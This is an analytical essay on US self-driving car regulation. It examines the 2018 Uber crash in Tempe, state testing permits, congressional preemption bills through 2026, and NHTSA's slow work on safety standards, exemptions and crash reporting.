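| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Standing still, then traveling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around; held back the brakes for one second |
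| 0.2 | 41 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | | Vasquez took the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It also discarded the record of an object's past positions whenever the object's label changed, a design choice that made the problem much worse. Herzberg's successive positions showed that she was walking steadily across the road, but the software repeatedly treated her as a new object. It treated a new object as stationary or, if the label lasted a moment, predicted that it would travel along its lane as cars and bicycles usually do.

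### Why the car did not brake

Impact was 1.2 seconds away when the software determined that the car was going to hit something. Uber had limited the software's braking to 7 meters per second squared (0.71 g) and the rate at which braking could increase to 5 meters per second cubed. When avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software delayed braking for one second to check for a false alarm or give the safety driver time to act. It did not alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it braked up to the limit only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had chosen not to have the car brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

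Removing the one-second pause alone would not have saved Herzberg. Uber's settings let braking increase by only 5 meters per second squared each second, so reaching the maximum of 7 would have taken 1.4 seconds, and the car had 1.2 seconds left before impact. Braking as hard as the settings allowed throughout that time would have slowed the car by only about 8 miles an hour. The larger failure came in the four seconds before that, when the software detected her but wrongly predicted her path.

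The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system with pedestrian detection, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, in 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real chance of missing her was probably lower, but a British testing organization, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle.

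### What the safety driver was doing

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that controlled the system, but the tablet had recorded no such use. While the car was moving on public roads that night, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down. During her first lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road.

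According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, enough to prevent the crash. But investigators called Vasquez's lapse a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. Research in aviation and other fields has found that the more reliable the machine is, the worse people are at noticing when it fails. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times with the software driving.

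Uber had made the safety driver's job harder. Until the fall of 2017 it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. A camera pointed at the safety driver, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. They knew phones were a problem, having caught 18 safety drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. They fired nine and retrained the other nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's recordings.

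### What the Board said about Uber, Arizona and NHTSA

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of any remedy for complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly because of the methamphetamine in her blood, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

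Arizona had updated its executive order on self-driving cars on March 1, 2018, seventeen days before the crash. The new order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to file a statement that the cars met certain basic conditions, though the state had no process for checking it. Uber always had someone inside, so it filed no statement. Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but in November 2019 any other company could still test as Uber had. The National Transportation Safety Board urged Arizona to require companies applying for a permit to submit a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before granting the permit.

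Ducey's chief of staff, Kirk Adams, told the Arizona Daily Star in 2018 that the state had not been wrong to allow the testing. That October, Ducey set up a research institute to study the technology and advise the state. In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the March 2018 order into law, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

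The Board criticized NHTSA in its report, though it did not list the agency among the causes of the crash. NHTSA had given companies little detail on what to write in its voluntary safety assessments, and did not evaluate the ones it received. Sixteen companies had submitted one, while 62 held permits to test in California. The Board recommended that NHTSA require assessments from anyone testing on public roads and judge whether the safeguards were adequate. In an added statement, the Board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, urged NHTSA to "put safety first and technology advancement second".

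### The criminal cases

The Yavapai County Attorney (2019) found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The case had gone to that office because the prosecutor in Maricopa County, where Tempe is, had worked with Uber. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family, as Meyer (2019) reported in Fortune.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). A law journal commentary on her case, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, explains that the court could reduce the felony to a misdemeanor if she completed her probation. The commentary also questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone in her position to respond instantly. She would have had several seconds to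 respond if she had been watching, but the research on complacency makes it doubtful that a company can count on anyone to keep watching night after night.

### Would a permit have prevented the crash?

One reason to think it would have is that Uber's failures were easy to find. An official who asked how the company kept its safety drivers attentive would have learned that it had cut the crew from two to one and seldom checked the cameras. If the official had also asked what happened in an emergency, the answer would have been that the car relied on that one person and that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own braking. Another reason is that Uber could fix these problems fairly quickly. By the time it resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had put a second person back in the car, installed cameras that sounded a chime when the driver looked away, and changed its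 radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on. It had also rewritten the software to keep an object's history when its label changed. In Uber's own simulation, the new software recognized Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the impact and avoided the crash.

Pennsylvania is an example of serious review. In July 2018 its transportation department published testing guidance that asked companies how they would deal with tired and inattentive operators. A company that wanted to test above 25 miles an hour had to use two people or give a single operator enhanced training. Six companies applied, and the department asked all six for more information before approving them. The scheme was voluntary, but every company testing in the state joined it.

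The opposing case is that Arizona would not have issued a permit like that in 2016. A realistic permit would have looked like California's, and Uber could have met most of its conditions without making any important changes. Vasquez had a valid license and three weeks of training, and Uber required its trainees to pass a written test and a driving test. The NTSB ruled out her licensing, experience and knowledge of the system as factors in the crash. A department that can issue a permit within 72 hours is probably not examining how a company supervises its staff.

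Reports to the state would not have raised an alarm either. Uber's cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the Uber. California's yearly count of how often the self-driving system switched off could even be misleading, because a company can lower its count by letting the software keep driving when it should switch off.

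The Board lists San Francisco among Uber's five test locations at the time of the crash, which suggests that Uber had by then obtained the California permit it once refused. If so, Uber did not change its software or its staffing under that permit, since its other Volvos ran the same software as the car in Tempe and the move to one safety driver was company policy.

I find the skeptical case convincing for the permits that states were issuing at the time, but not for a permit that depended on a real review. The obvious objection is that I am judging the stricter permit with hindsight. Pennsylvania's officials told investigators that the Tempe crash had significantly influenced their guidance, so nobody can assume they would have asked the same questions two years earlier. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, a spring 2018 essay in Issues in Science and Technology that went to press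 as the news from Tempe arrived, called this pattern "governance by accident".

But the danger was already known. In March 2015, SAE published guidelines for road tests that covered operator training and supervision. In 2017, the NTSB cited driver inattention and overreliance on automation in its findings on a fatal Tesla crash in Florida. A state with a few engineers on a review panel in 2017 could have known to ask about these issues.

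Even if one state had required a strict permit, Uber could have moved to another, as it did in December 2016. That is an argument for a national rule on testing, or at least for many states asking companies the same questions. The Board recommended the latter through the association of state motor vehicle administrators.

### Verdicts on the two pieces of advice

RAND and the Mercatus Center had advised states to hold off on writing rules, predicting that early ones would age badly. That prediction held up for rules about the cars themselves. Nevada wrote the most ambitious of these, and within eight years it had barred its own department from adding requirements and begun repealing the rules. The prediction did not hold up for testing permits. Uber left California, but 62 companies held permits there by January 2019, so the permits did not drive the industry away.

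The advice to refrain was never fully tried for vehicle testing. Arizona came closest to following it, and the Board listed the state's weak oversight as a factor in Herzberg's death. But the crash would show that the advice failed only if the alternative available at the time would have saved her, and an ordinary permit requirement probably would not have.

In 2013 NHTSA advised states to set conditions for testing, and in 2016 it advised them to require applications. The 2016 advice rested on a forecast that states would keep regulating, which proved correct. Whether issuing permits prevents crashes remains untested. The NTSB noted that nobody had done a comprehensive study of whether state rules made testing safer. The one scheme that looked demanding enough to have stopped Uber began four months after the crash.

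## 2017 to 2026: the attempts to override state law

The patchwork of state laws that Fagnant and Kockelman had warned about in 2013 was already forming when Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Members of Congress began trying to replace the state laws with federal law in 2017, but by December 2026 none of their bills had become law. States had so much room to act partly because of advice from NHTSA and others.

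### Why the states were free to act

Under the Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, state rules on cars have to match federal standards only where such standards exist. The Supreme Court applied that clause quite literally in *Freightliner Corp. v. Myrick* (1995). Two tractor-trailers without antilock brakes had jackknifed into oncoming traffic in Georgia, which led to lawsuits against the manufacturers. NHTSA had written a truck brake standard, but a court had suspended the relevant part in 1978. The Supreme Court held that with no federal standard in effect, state law had nothing to match, and it let the suits go ahead.

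Automated driving is in the same position, because NHTSA has no standard for how well the software must drive. If every state had followed the agency's 2013 advice to write no standards either, the law would have been uniform only because no state had any. But the advice did not bind legislatures, and a single state could end that uniformity, as Nevada, Florida and California already had.

With a federal standard, by contrast, a single NHTSA decision overrides every conflicting state rule on the subject, whether or not the state agrees. By putting off its own standards, NHTSA gave up its only tool for getting the uniform law it wanted.

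The 2016 policy had the same gap. The Department of Transportation asked states to leave regulation of the technology's performance to NHTSA, but NHTSA had no rule on it, only a voluntary 15-point safety assessment, which did not override state law.

Fagnant and Kockelman had hoped that national guidelines would make state rules consistent, as the federal rulebook for road signs does. That precedent is weaker than it looks because federal highway regulations require states to adopt the rulebook or something close to it, whereas nothing required them to adopt the Model State Policy.

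### The bills of 2017

Congress could have closed the gap itself. In July 2017 the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 3388) by 54 to 0, and on September 6 the full House passed it by voice vote.

The bill would have barred states and cities from keeping any rule on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless it was identical to a federal standard. Since there was no federal standard for automated driving, state rules of this type would have become void at once. NHTSA would then have had two years to write a rule requiring companies to certify their safety assessments. States would have kept their powers over registration, licensing, insurance, crash investigations and traffic, provided they did not use them to restrict the vehicles' design or performance unreasonably.

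The Senate's version, the AV START Act (S. 1885), cleared the Commerce Committee in October 2017. It would have required companies to report to the Department on nine subjects, including cybersecurity, crashworthiness and what the vehicle does after a crash, and barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles on those subjects. This was narrower on paper than the House bill, but one of the nine subjects was "system safety", and it is hard to think of a performance rule that falls outside it.

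Both bills would also have raised the cap on exemptions, which is 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. The House bill would have allowed 25,000 in the first year and 100,000 by the third, and the Senate bill would have allowed 15,000, rising to 80,000. Neither bill covered heavy trucks, which the Teamsters union had lobbied to keep out.

Safety groups objected that Congress would override state rules before any federal ones existed, and that the new caps would allow far too many exempt vehicles on the road. Trial lawyers wanted a ban on forced arbitration, because a passenger who taps "accept" in a robotaxi app may give up the right to sue. City governments feared that companies would use the ban on "unreasonable" restrictions to challenge ordinary traffic and curb rules.

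These objections mattered more in the Senate than in the House. The sponsors hoped to pass the AV START Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Several Democrats did so, including Dianne Feinstein of California, and after March 2018 they could cite the fatal crash in Tempe. That December the sponsors tried and failed to attach a revised version to the year-end spending bill. Both bills lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2019.

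Few companies ever got far enough for the disputed caps on exemptions to matter. Fischer (2026) notes in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that NHTSA did not exempt a purpose-built robotaxi for commercial use until 2026, when Zoox received an exemption under the old cap. A higher cap might have persuaded more companies to apply, but the agency's slowness seems to have held companies back more.

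### The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026

On February 5, 2026, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio, who sponsored the 2017 House bill, introduced a new SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) that takes a different approach to preemption. Under the text in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a state could not keep a law that "prohibits in whole or in part" the sale of an automated vehicle, or its introduction into interstate commerce, if the maker has developed a safety case for it.

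The bill would bar companies from selling an automated vehicle without a safety case, which is a structured argument by the maker, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case would have to support the conclusion that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". It would describe the hardware and software, the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, and the analysis of what could go wrong. It would also explain how the vehicle detects pedestrians and cyclists, responds to school buses and emergency vehicles, obeys local traffic law, and stops safely when it cannot continue. NHTSA would have until September 30, 2027 to turn this duty into a safety standard, and would have to tell Congress why if it missed the date.

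The maker would have to give NHTSA its safety case only if the agency asked for it. State rules now give way to standards that NHTSA has written, but under the bill they could give way to a safety case that a company had written about its own product and that no official had read. The company would still be breaking federal law if its safety case did not meet the bill's requirements.

It is unclear how much state law the bill would override, and a court would probably have to decide. The bill would clearly override a ban on selling driverless cars, but a state might let anyone buy the car and require a permit to run it as a taxi. The state would argue that it is regulating use, which the bill does not mention, and that the bill expressly preserves its authority over traffic laws, registration, vehicle inspections, insurance and congestion. The company would argue that a robotaxi that cannot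 carry passengers has been kept out of commerce "in part". The 2017 House bill included licensing among the powers that states would keep, and the 2026 list leaves it out, which helps the company.

The bill would bar states from requiring manufacturers to report a "covered crash", meaning one that kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, sets off an airbag, hits a person outside a car, or leaves a vehicle needing a tow. Companies would report these to a federal database, which state agencies could consult. Oddly, a state could apparently still require reports of minor crashes, such as a scraped bumper, because the ban applies only to covered crashes.

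A House subcommittee approved the bill 12 to 11 on February 10. Latta argued that there were no national standards to reassure passengers and the public (Briceno, 2026, *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). In testimony a month earlier, Brooks (2026) of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had expressed "grave concerns about the broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

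The narrow vote contrasts with the 54 to 0 vote of 2017. One plausible reason is that in 2017 almost nobody had ridden in a driverless car, so preemption looked like a technical matter, whereas by 2026 the cars were on the streets of several large cities and had both supporters and opponents. The full committee left the bill out when it met in May. It approved a broader vehicle safety bill that day by 48 votes to 1, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Advances 16 Bills to Full House* (2026).

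### Automated trucks

The 2017 bills left out trucks, but the truck provisions were the most successful of 2026. Those provisions are in the BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion bill for roads and transit, which the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved on May 22 by 62 votes to 2. The law firm Holland & Knight's summary of the bill, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026), has a premature title, because only the committee had voted.

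The bill would give the Department two years to write a safety standard for automated trucks and buses. As in the SELF DRIVE Act, the maker would write a safety case, but the test would be more definite: the vehicle would have to be at least as safe as one with a human driver. Any vehicle that mainly carries children, or that carries placarded hazardous materials, would need a person on board. Remote drivers would need the proper license, have to work from the United States, and face limits on their hours.

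Critics and lawyers have read the preemption clause in the BUILD America 250 Act very differently. Jacobin's *Congress Is Trying to Preempt State Robotruck Regulations* (2026) described it as a provision to stop states from setting safeguards, added after fierce lobbying by the industry. *The BUILD America 250 Act*, by the law firm Sidley, calls the preemption narrow. The text supports Sidley's reading. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *BUILD America 250 Act Section by Section* explains that the clause extends an existing federal power over state trucking rules to automated trucks.

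That power belongs to the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the agency that regulates trucking companies. To override a state rule requiring a human in every automated truck, FMCSA would first have to find that the rule was stricter than the federal one, which it would be, since the bill requires a human only for certain loads. The agency would also have to find that the state's rule had no safety benefit, was incompatible with federal rules, or placed an unreasonable burden on interstate commerce. A trucking company could not ask a court to strike the rule down on this ground, because only the agency can start the process.

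FMCSA has rarely used its power to override state law. Its best-known attempt was in 2018, against California's meal and rest break rules for truck drivers. A federal appeals court upheld that decision by deferring to the agency's reading of the statute, but Sidley points out that courts no longer owe agencies that deference. Still, a determined administration could use the power much more often, so the critics' fear has some basis.

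Rep. Fong's *AMERICA DRIVES Act* (2025), a separate bill, took a more direct approach and would have overridden state laws that require a human in an automated truck. The committee's bill left out that provision, which probably helps to explain the 62 votes.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

| Bill | State rules it would displace | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2017 | Any rule on the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles that is not identical to a federal standard | Passed the House, lapsed in January 2019 |
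| AV START Act, 2017 | Rules on design, construction or performance within nine subjects | Cleared a Senate committee, lapsed in January 2019 |
| SELF DRIVE Act, 2026 | Bans, in whole or in part, on vehicles that have a safety case, and state reporting of serious crashes | Cleared a House subcommittee |
| BUILD America 250 Act, 2026 | Truck rules stricter than federal ones, if FMCSA also makes a further finding against them | Cleared a House committee |

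The truck provisions depended on a highway bill that had stalled by late June over fees on electric vehicles, rail safety and the Senate's timetable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Highway Bill in Limbo Over EV Fees, Rail Safety, Senate Timing* (2026). Congress instead extended the existing highway law to December 11, according to AASHTO Journal's *House Passes Senate CR to Extend Federal Gov't Funding*.

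The midterm elections gave Democrats control of the House from January. Three days after the vote, Davis (2026) wrote in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* that the full House had never debated the bill and was unlikely to in the fewer than 20 working days that remained. He urged Democrats to abandon it, mainly because of its priorities for roads and transit. But Wilson (2026) reported in *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* that Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the committee, said they were not starting from scratch. The truck provisions therefore have a fair chance of returning in 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act is not part of a larger bill, and its sponsors would have to begin again.

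Congress has failed to override state law by statute, and the executive branch has not tried to do so by policy. The Department's national strategy for automated vehicles, released on September 3, 2026, replaced its policy statements going back to 2016. But Fischer points out that it left the division of work between NHTSA and the states unchanged. The strategy does note one way their work now overlaps. When an automated car runs a red light, a state or city may treat it as a traffic violation, and NHTSA may treat it as evidence of a defect.

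The Department still complains about a patchwork of state laws, as it did in 2016. In July 2026 NHTSA announced a $5 million research project to inform a national standard that would "eliminate the patchwork regulatory landscape", according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update*.

### When states override cities

States resist proposals in Congress to override their laws, but several have overridden their own cities. A 2017 Texas law allows automated vehicles to run without a human inside and forbids cities to regulate their operation. When robotaxis arrived in Austin, the city could ask the companies to cooperate but could not cap their fleets or require a city permit.

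California has reached a similar result in a different way, because state agencies issue the permits for robotaxis and San Francisco issues none. The city's complaints include traffic jams on July 4, 2026 and cars that malfunctioned during power outages. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) describes the city's decision to take these complaints to the federal government.

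Washington, D.C. shows what a city like Austin might do if it had a state's powers, because federal vehicle law treats the District as a state. A bill before its council in July 2026 would let companies run driverless services under a permit, but would cap the number of vehicles and tax each mile they travel. Part of the revenue would go to affected workers and part to the transit agency. The companies supported the bill in general but objected to the caps and the tax (Eno Center).

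The usual argument for letting states override local rules is that a robotaxi crosses city limits several times an hour, and no company could follow a different rulebook in each suburb. This is a good argument against local rules on how a car drives, but a weaker one against letting cities decide where a hundred cars wait for passengers on a holiday evening, which cities have always done.

### Did the patchwork slow the cars?

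The industry wants a federal framework. CCJ's *Bill establishing federal rules for driverless trucks*, a trade magazine article, quotes praise for the "first-ever federal framework" in the BUILD America 250 Act as a sign that Congress recognized the potential of automated trucking. AVIA, the industry's trade association, told House leaders in a letter that China was moving aggressively to dominate the market and that a federal framework would help keep America ahead. It also wrote that its members had driven more than 360 million autonomous miles on American public roads, which suggests that the patchwork of state laws had not prevented extensive driving.

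Robotaxis are the easiest way to check whether conflicting state rules were a serious barrier. By 2026 they were carrying passengers in Arizona, California, Georgia, Nevada and Texas, whose rules differed widely. Arizona had invited companies in with few conditions, while California required permits. Waymo ran the same model of car in Phoenix and San Francisco, whereas a serious barrier would be expected to keep a company in one type of state.

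It could do this partly because a robotaxi rarely leaves its home city. Most of the early advisers were thinking of cars that families would buy in one state and drive to another, which 50 different rulebooks would have made difficult. A fleet operator only has to satisfy the state it operates in. The problem remains where a metropolitan area crosses a border. The District did not allow cars to operate without a driver in 2026, so a robotaxi that picked up a passenger in Arlington, Virginia, could not have taken her across the river to the Capitol.

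The timing of launches in Texas is also evidence that the patchwork of state laws did not hold the cars back. Texas opened its roads to driverless vehicles in 2017 and kept its cities from interfering, which is close to what the industry was asking Congress for. But Waymo did not offer public rides in Austin until 2025, the same year Aurora began running driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. State law cannot explain that eight-year gap, and the slipping launch dates in Eno's 2019 report suggest that companies needed the time to make the technology work.

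The industry has a much better case for overriding state law when it comes to trucks. Long-haul trucks routinely cross state lines, and until 2026 California did not allow automated trucks weighing more than about 10,000 pounds, even for testing. A driverless truck from Texas could not continue past Arizona into California. California created a path for automated freight in April 2026, and the Teamsters sued that summer, claiming that the state had not properly studied the economic and human harms.

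That is a real drawback, though it came more from one large state's ban than from conflicting rules. The 2017 bills would not have removed it, because they did not cover heavy trucks. Autonomous trucking was growing elsewhere anyway. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, August 2026) described an industry moving from testing to deployment despite public wariness and lawsuits.

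Nobody knows how fast the industry would have grown under a single federal law. Legal uncertainty may have deterred investors, and companies spent money on lobbying and applications state by state. But judging by where the cars run, inconsistent rules seem to have mostly added expense, while outright bans kept the cars out.

### What the states and cities can show

The states' best argument is that there was nothing to defer to. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Advocates Urges You to Oppose the AI Moratorium Language* made it in 2025, when Congress was considering a pause on state AI laws that would have swept in state protections on automated vehicles. The group argued that states' protections should stand, especially in the absence of federal rules. (The idea of overriding state AI laws has persisted, and a bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would do so for three years, according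 to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).)

Cities also found problems before federal regulators acted on them. Robotaxis' poor interactions with firefighters and police first came to light in the cities where the cars ran earliest. In July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the companies telling them to improve these interactions, and Representative Kevin Mullin of California introduced a bill to make the agency set minimum standards. A federal code written in 2017 would probably have missed much of this, because hardly anyone had yet seen a driverless car encounter a fire engine. If the code had also barred states from adding their own rules, they would have had to wait for NHTSA to notice the problem.

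This argument supports letting states act while federal rules are missing, but not 50 permanent sets of rules on how software should drive. Many of the people who make it also want strong federal standards. The two sides disagree mainly about timing. The industry wants to preempt state law first and let NHTSA fill in the details later, while safety groups want to wait until there are adequate federal standards to replace it. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 attempts a compromise by having companies write safety cases in the meantime, but whether that is enough depends on whether anyone checks them.

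### Verdicts on the preemption advice

Fagnant and Kockelman forecast that without national guidelines, manufacturers could face 50 sets of state requirements. The forecast largely held up, as states set different requirements. National guidelines remain untested as a remedy. The Department published guidelines in 2016, but it had no standards to back them, and nobody can tell how much state laws would have differed without them.

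In 2016 the Department predicted that inconsistent state laws would keep a manufacturer from developing a single fleet for the whole country. The forecast was wrong for robotaxis but held up for heavy trucks, at least in its broader sense, because California's ban kept driverless trucks off one of the country's main freight routes. The Department also asked states to leave vehicle performance to NHTSA. That advice remains untested because NHTSA never issued the standards that would have made it reasonable for states to defer.

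Villasenor advised Congress not to displace state injury law. So far it has not, partly because of stalemate and partly because all four bills preserved injured people's right to sue under state law. His forecast that any single federal liability rule would contain mistakes is untested because Congress has never enacted one.

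## 2016 to 2026: federal safety standards for driverless cars

In 2013 NHTSA hoped its research would support basic safety requirements for automated driving by 2017. In December 2026 it still had no standard for how well the software must drive, although it had been asking the states since 2016 to leave that to the federal government. It waited mainly because it thought rules written too early could do more harm than good, which was much the same reason RAND and the Mercatus Center had given state lawmakers.

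### What a standard has to measure

A federal safety standard needs something to measure, a minimum level that every vehicle must reach, and a test. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a notice that asked the public how the government should oversee automated driving, explains that by law a standard must be practicable and objective. One federal appeals court has held that "objective" means testers can measure compliance and repeat the measurement. Manufacturers certify their own cars, so they also need to know before a sale whether a car passes.

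Brakes suit this system well because anyone with a track and the right instruments can check whether a car passes. In one test under the federal brake standard, a driver pushes the pedal with no more than a set force, and the car must stop from 100 kilometers an hour (62 mph) within 70 meters.

Driving skill is hard to write into a federal safety standard. "Drive as well as a careful person" is a sensible aim, but it gives a tester nothing to measure. "Stop for a dummy in a crosswalk 40 meters ahead" is easy to measure but covers a tiny part of driving. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg might well have passed a crosswalk test, because Uber had allowed for pedestrians in crosswalks but not for people crossing elsewhere.

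In its 2020 notice NHTSA considered an obstacle course with varied weather, traffic and unpredictable dummies. It concluded that no course could come close to reproducing the situations a car meets on real roads, though a course might set a baseline, as crash tests do by staging a few of the many possible crashes. There were other difficulties:

- A car that only drives below 30 miles an hour needs a different test from one that uses freeways.
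- Cameras, radar and lidar fail in different ways, so a detailed rule on sensors might need separate requirements for each and would go out of date with the next invention.
- Companies keep changing the software after they sell or deploy the car.

NHTSA had already written one standard too early. In the 1970s it required heavy trucks to stop in much shorter distances than existing trucks could manage, without locking their wheels. Manufacturers had to design stronger brakes and, in effect, fit antilock systems. Those systems proved unreliable, which made drivers more likely to lose control. Outside interference with early sensors left some trucks with no brakes. A federal appeals court threw out the requirements in 1978. *Freightliner*, the 1995 case about trucks without antilock brakes, stemmed from that ruling, so by acting too early NHTSA also lost the power to override state law on the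 subject for years.

Regulation of electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, went better. Carmakers began developing the technology in the late 1980s and were already fitting it to 29 percent of 2006 models by the time NHTSA proposed to require it, so the agency could look at real crashes before it decided.

The law did not force NHTSA to wait for automated driving to mature. The agency may write standards that require new technology, and it has set minimum requirements for optional equipment. For example, it wrote rules against electric shock and explosion in anticipation of electric and natural gas vehicles. A similar rule for automated driving would have applied only to cars that had it. Waiting was therefore a choice, and whether it was a good one depends partly on what NHTSA did in the meantime.

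### Treating software as the driver

Google was developing a small car with no steering wheel or pedals, and wrote to NHTSA to ask who would count as "the driver", a term the federal standards often use. In February 2016 NHTSA replied that it would treat the software as the driver for this design.

This settled some questions of wording, but the brake standard requires a foot control, and NHTSA said it could not remove that requirement through interpretation. Google would need an exemption or a change to the rule.

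Changing the rule also meant finding another way to test the brakes. NHTSA (2019) listed six options. A tester could watch the car drive normally, run a preprogrammed test mode, or control the car from outside. The agency could also accept simulations or technical documents, or test a similar vehicle that had human controls. None is perfect. For example, a similar vehicle might not brake exactly like the one on sale. But these are ordinary engineering problems. According to the National Law Review, a general rulemaking on the subject had been on NHTSA's agenda since 2018. The agency did not propose to drop the foot control requirement until June 2026.

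### A shorter checklist that few companies completed

In September 2017 NHTSA replaced its 15-point safety assessment with *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, a 12-point version that drops privacy, ethics, and registration and certification. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* explains that companies may show how they address these points by publishing a voluntary self-assessment, which NHTSA lists on its website.

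Few companies had filed safety self-assessments with NHTSA by 2019, the investigation of the Tempe crash found. NHTSA did not grade the assessments, so careful companies gained little by filing them, and there was no penalty for careless companies that did not.

The Department issued broader policy documents in 2018 and 2020, but the technical guidance for developers stayed as it was in 2017. In September 2026 NHTSA was preparing a successor, which will also be voluntary. Fischer expects it to cover remote operation, software updates, emergency responders and how companies manage safety.

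### Exemptions

In February 2020, NHTSA exempted an automated vehicle for commercial use for the first time. The vehicle was Nuro's small, slow delivery robot, which had no room for people. The exemption allowed up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, subject to reporting conditions, and let Nuro leave out equipment that protects or helps a driver, such as mirrors and a windshield.

Nuro had applied in October 2018, so the decision took about sixteen months, although the 2016 policy had promised to decide simple requests in six. General Motors asked in January 2018 to deploy cars without steering wheels and had no decision when it withdrew the request in 2020. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), a status report from July, acknowledges that the old process was too slow for automated vehicles. The agency had been trying to write one fixed set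 of conditions for the whole life of a vehicle, even though the vehicle's software and the places it could drive kept changing.

Since June 2025 NHTSA has used operational authorizations instead. The exemption sets permanent terms, and a separate authorization sets what a company's cars may do at a given time. The company can ask to do more as its technology improves, and NHTSA can change the authorization if there is a safety problem. In July 2026 Zoox became the first robotaxi company to receive a commercial exemption under this system.

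Exemptions for research and demonstrations have been easier to get. By the end of 2025, NHTSA had issued them for more than 460 imported automated vehicles. Zoox received the first such exemption for American-built cars, and it covered all the purpose-built cars Zoox then had on public roads, according to NHTSA's report to Congress, *Research and Rulemaking Activities*.

In July 2026 NHTSA was also reviewing Robomart's request for a low-speed vehicle with no driver on board, and another request, for a driverless transit shuttle, was pending in September.

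### The order to report crashes

Until June 2021, NHTSA learned of crashes involving automated driving from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it. That month it ordered companies to report them. The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance.

NHTSA loosened the order in April 2025, effective June 16. Companies no longer have to report a crash that another company has already reported, or file a monthly report when they have had no crashes. The agency also changed some deadlines and stopped requiring reports of certain crashes that it had seldom followed up on. NHTSA says companies must still report most of the crashes they had to report before.

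From June to the end of 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving driver assistance. NHTSA's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and led to seven recalls by July 2026. The agency was then drafting a rule to make the reporting requirement permanent. The counts alone do not show how safe the cars are, because judging that also requires knowing how far they drove and who was at fault. Still, the order gave NHTSA facts that the voluntary assessments never provided.

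### The 2022 rule and AV STEP

In 2022 NHTSA finished its first rule for cars without human controls. It adapted the standards on protecting people in a crash, which assumed that someone sat behind a steering wheel. A car without a steering wheel must now protect a person in the left front seat as it would a front passenger, and vehicles that carry goods and no people need not meet the occupant protection requirements.

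The rule was useful, but it did not address the foot brake, and it suited cars with ordinary rows of seats better than designs like Zoox's, in which passengers face each other. In December 2025, NHTSA's researchers still listed unusual seating as a problem under nine standards.

NHTSA's *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025), known as AV STEP, was more ambitious. It proposed a voluntary national program in which NHTSA would evaluate and oversee automated vehicles, and companies would accept closer scrutiny in return for a new route to exemptions. NHTSA published the proposal on January 15, 2025, five days before President Trump took office. Its July 2026 status report does not mention AV STEP, which suggests that the agency has set it aside.

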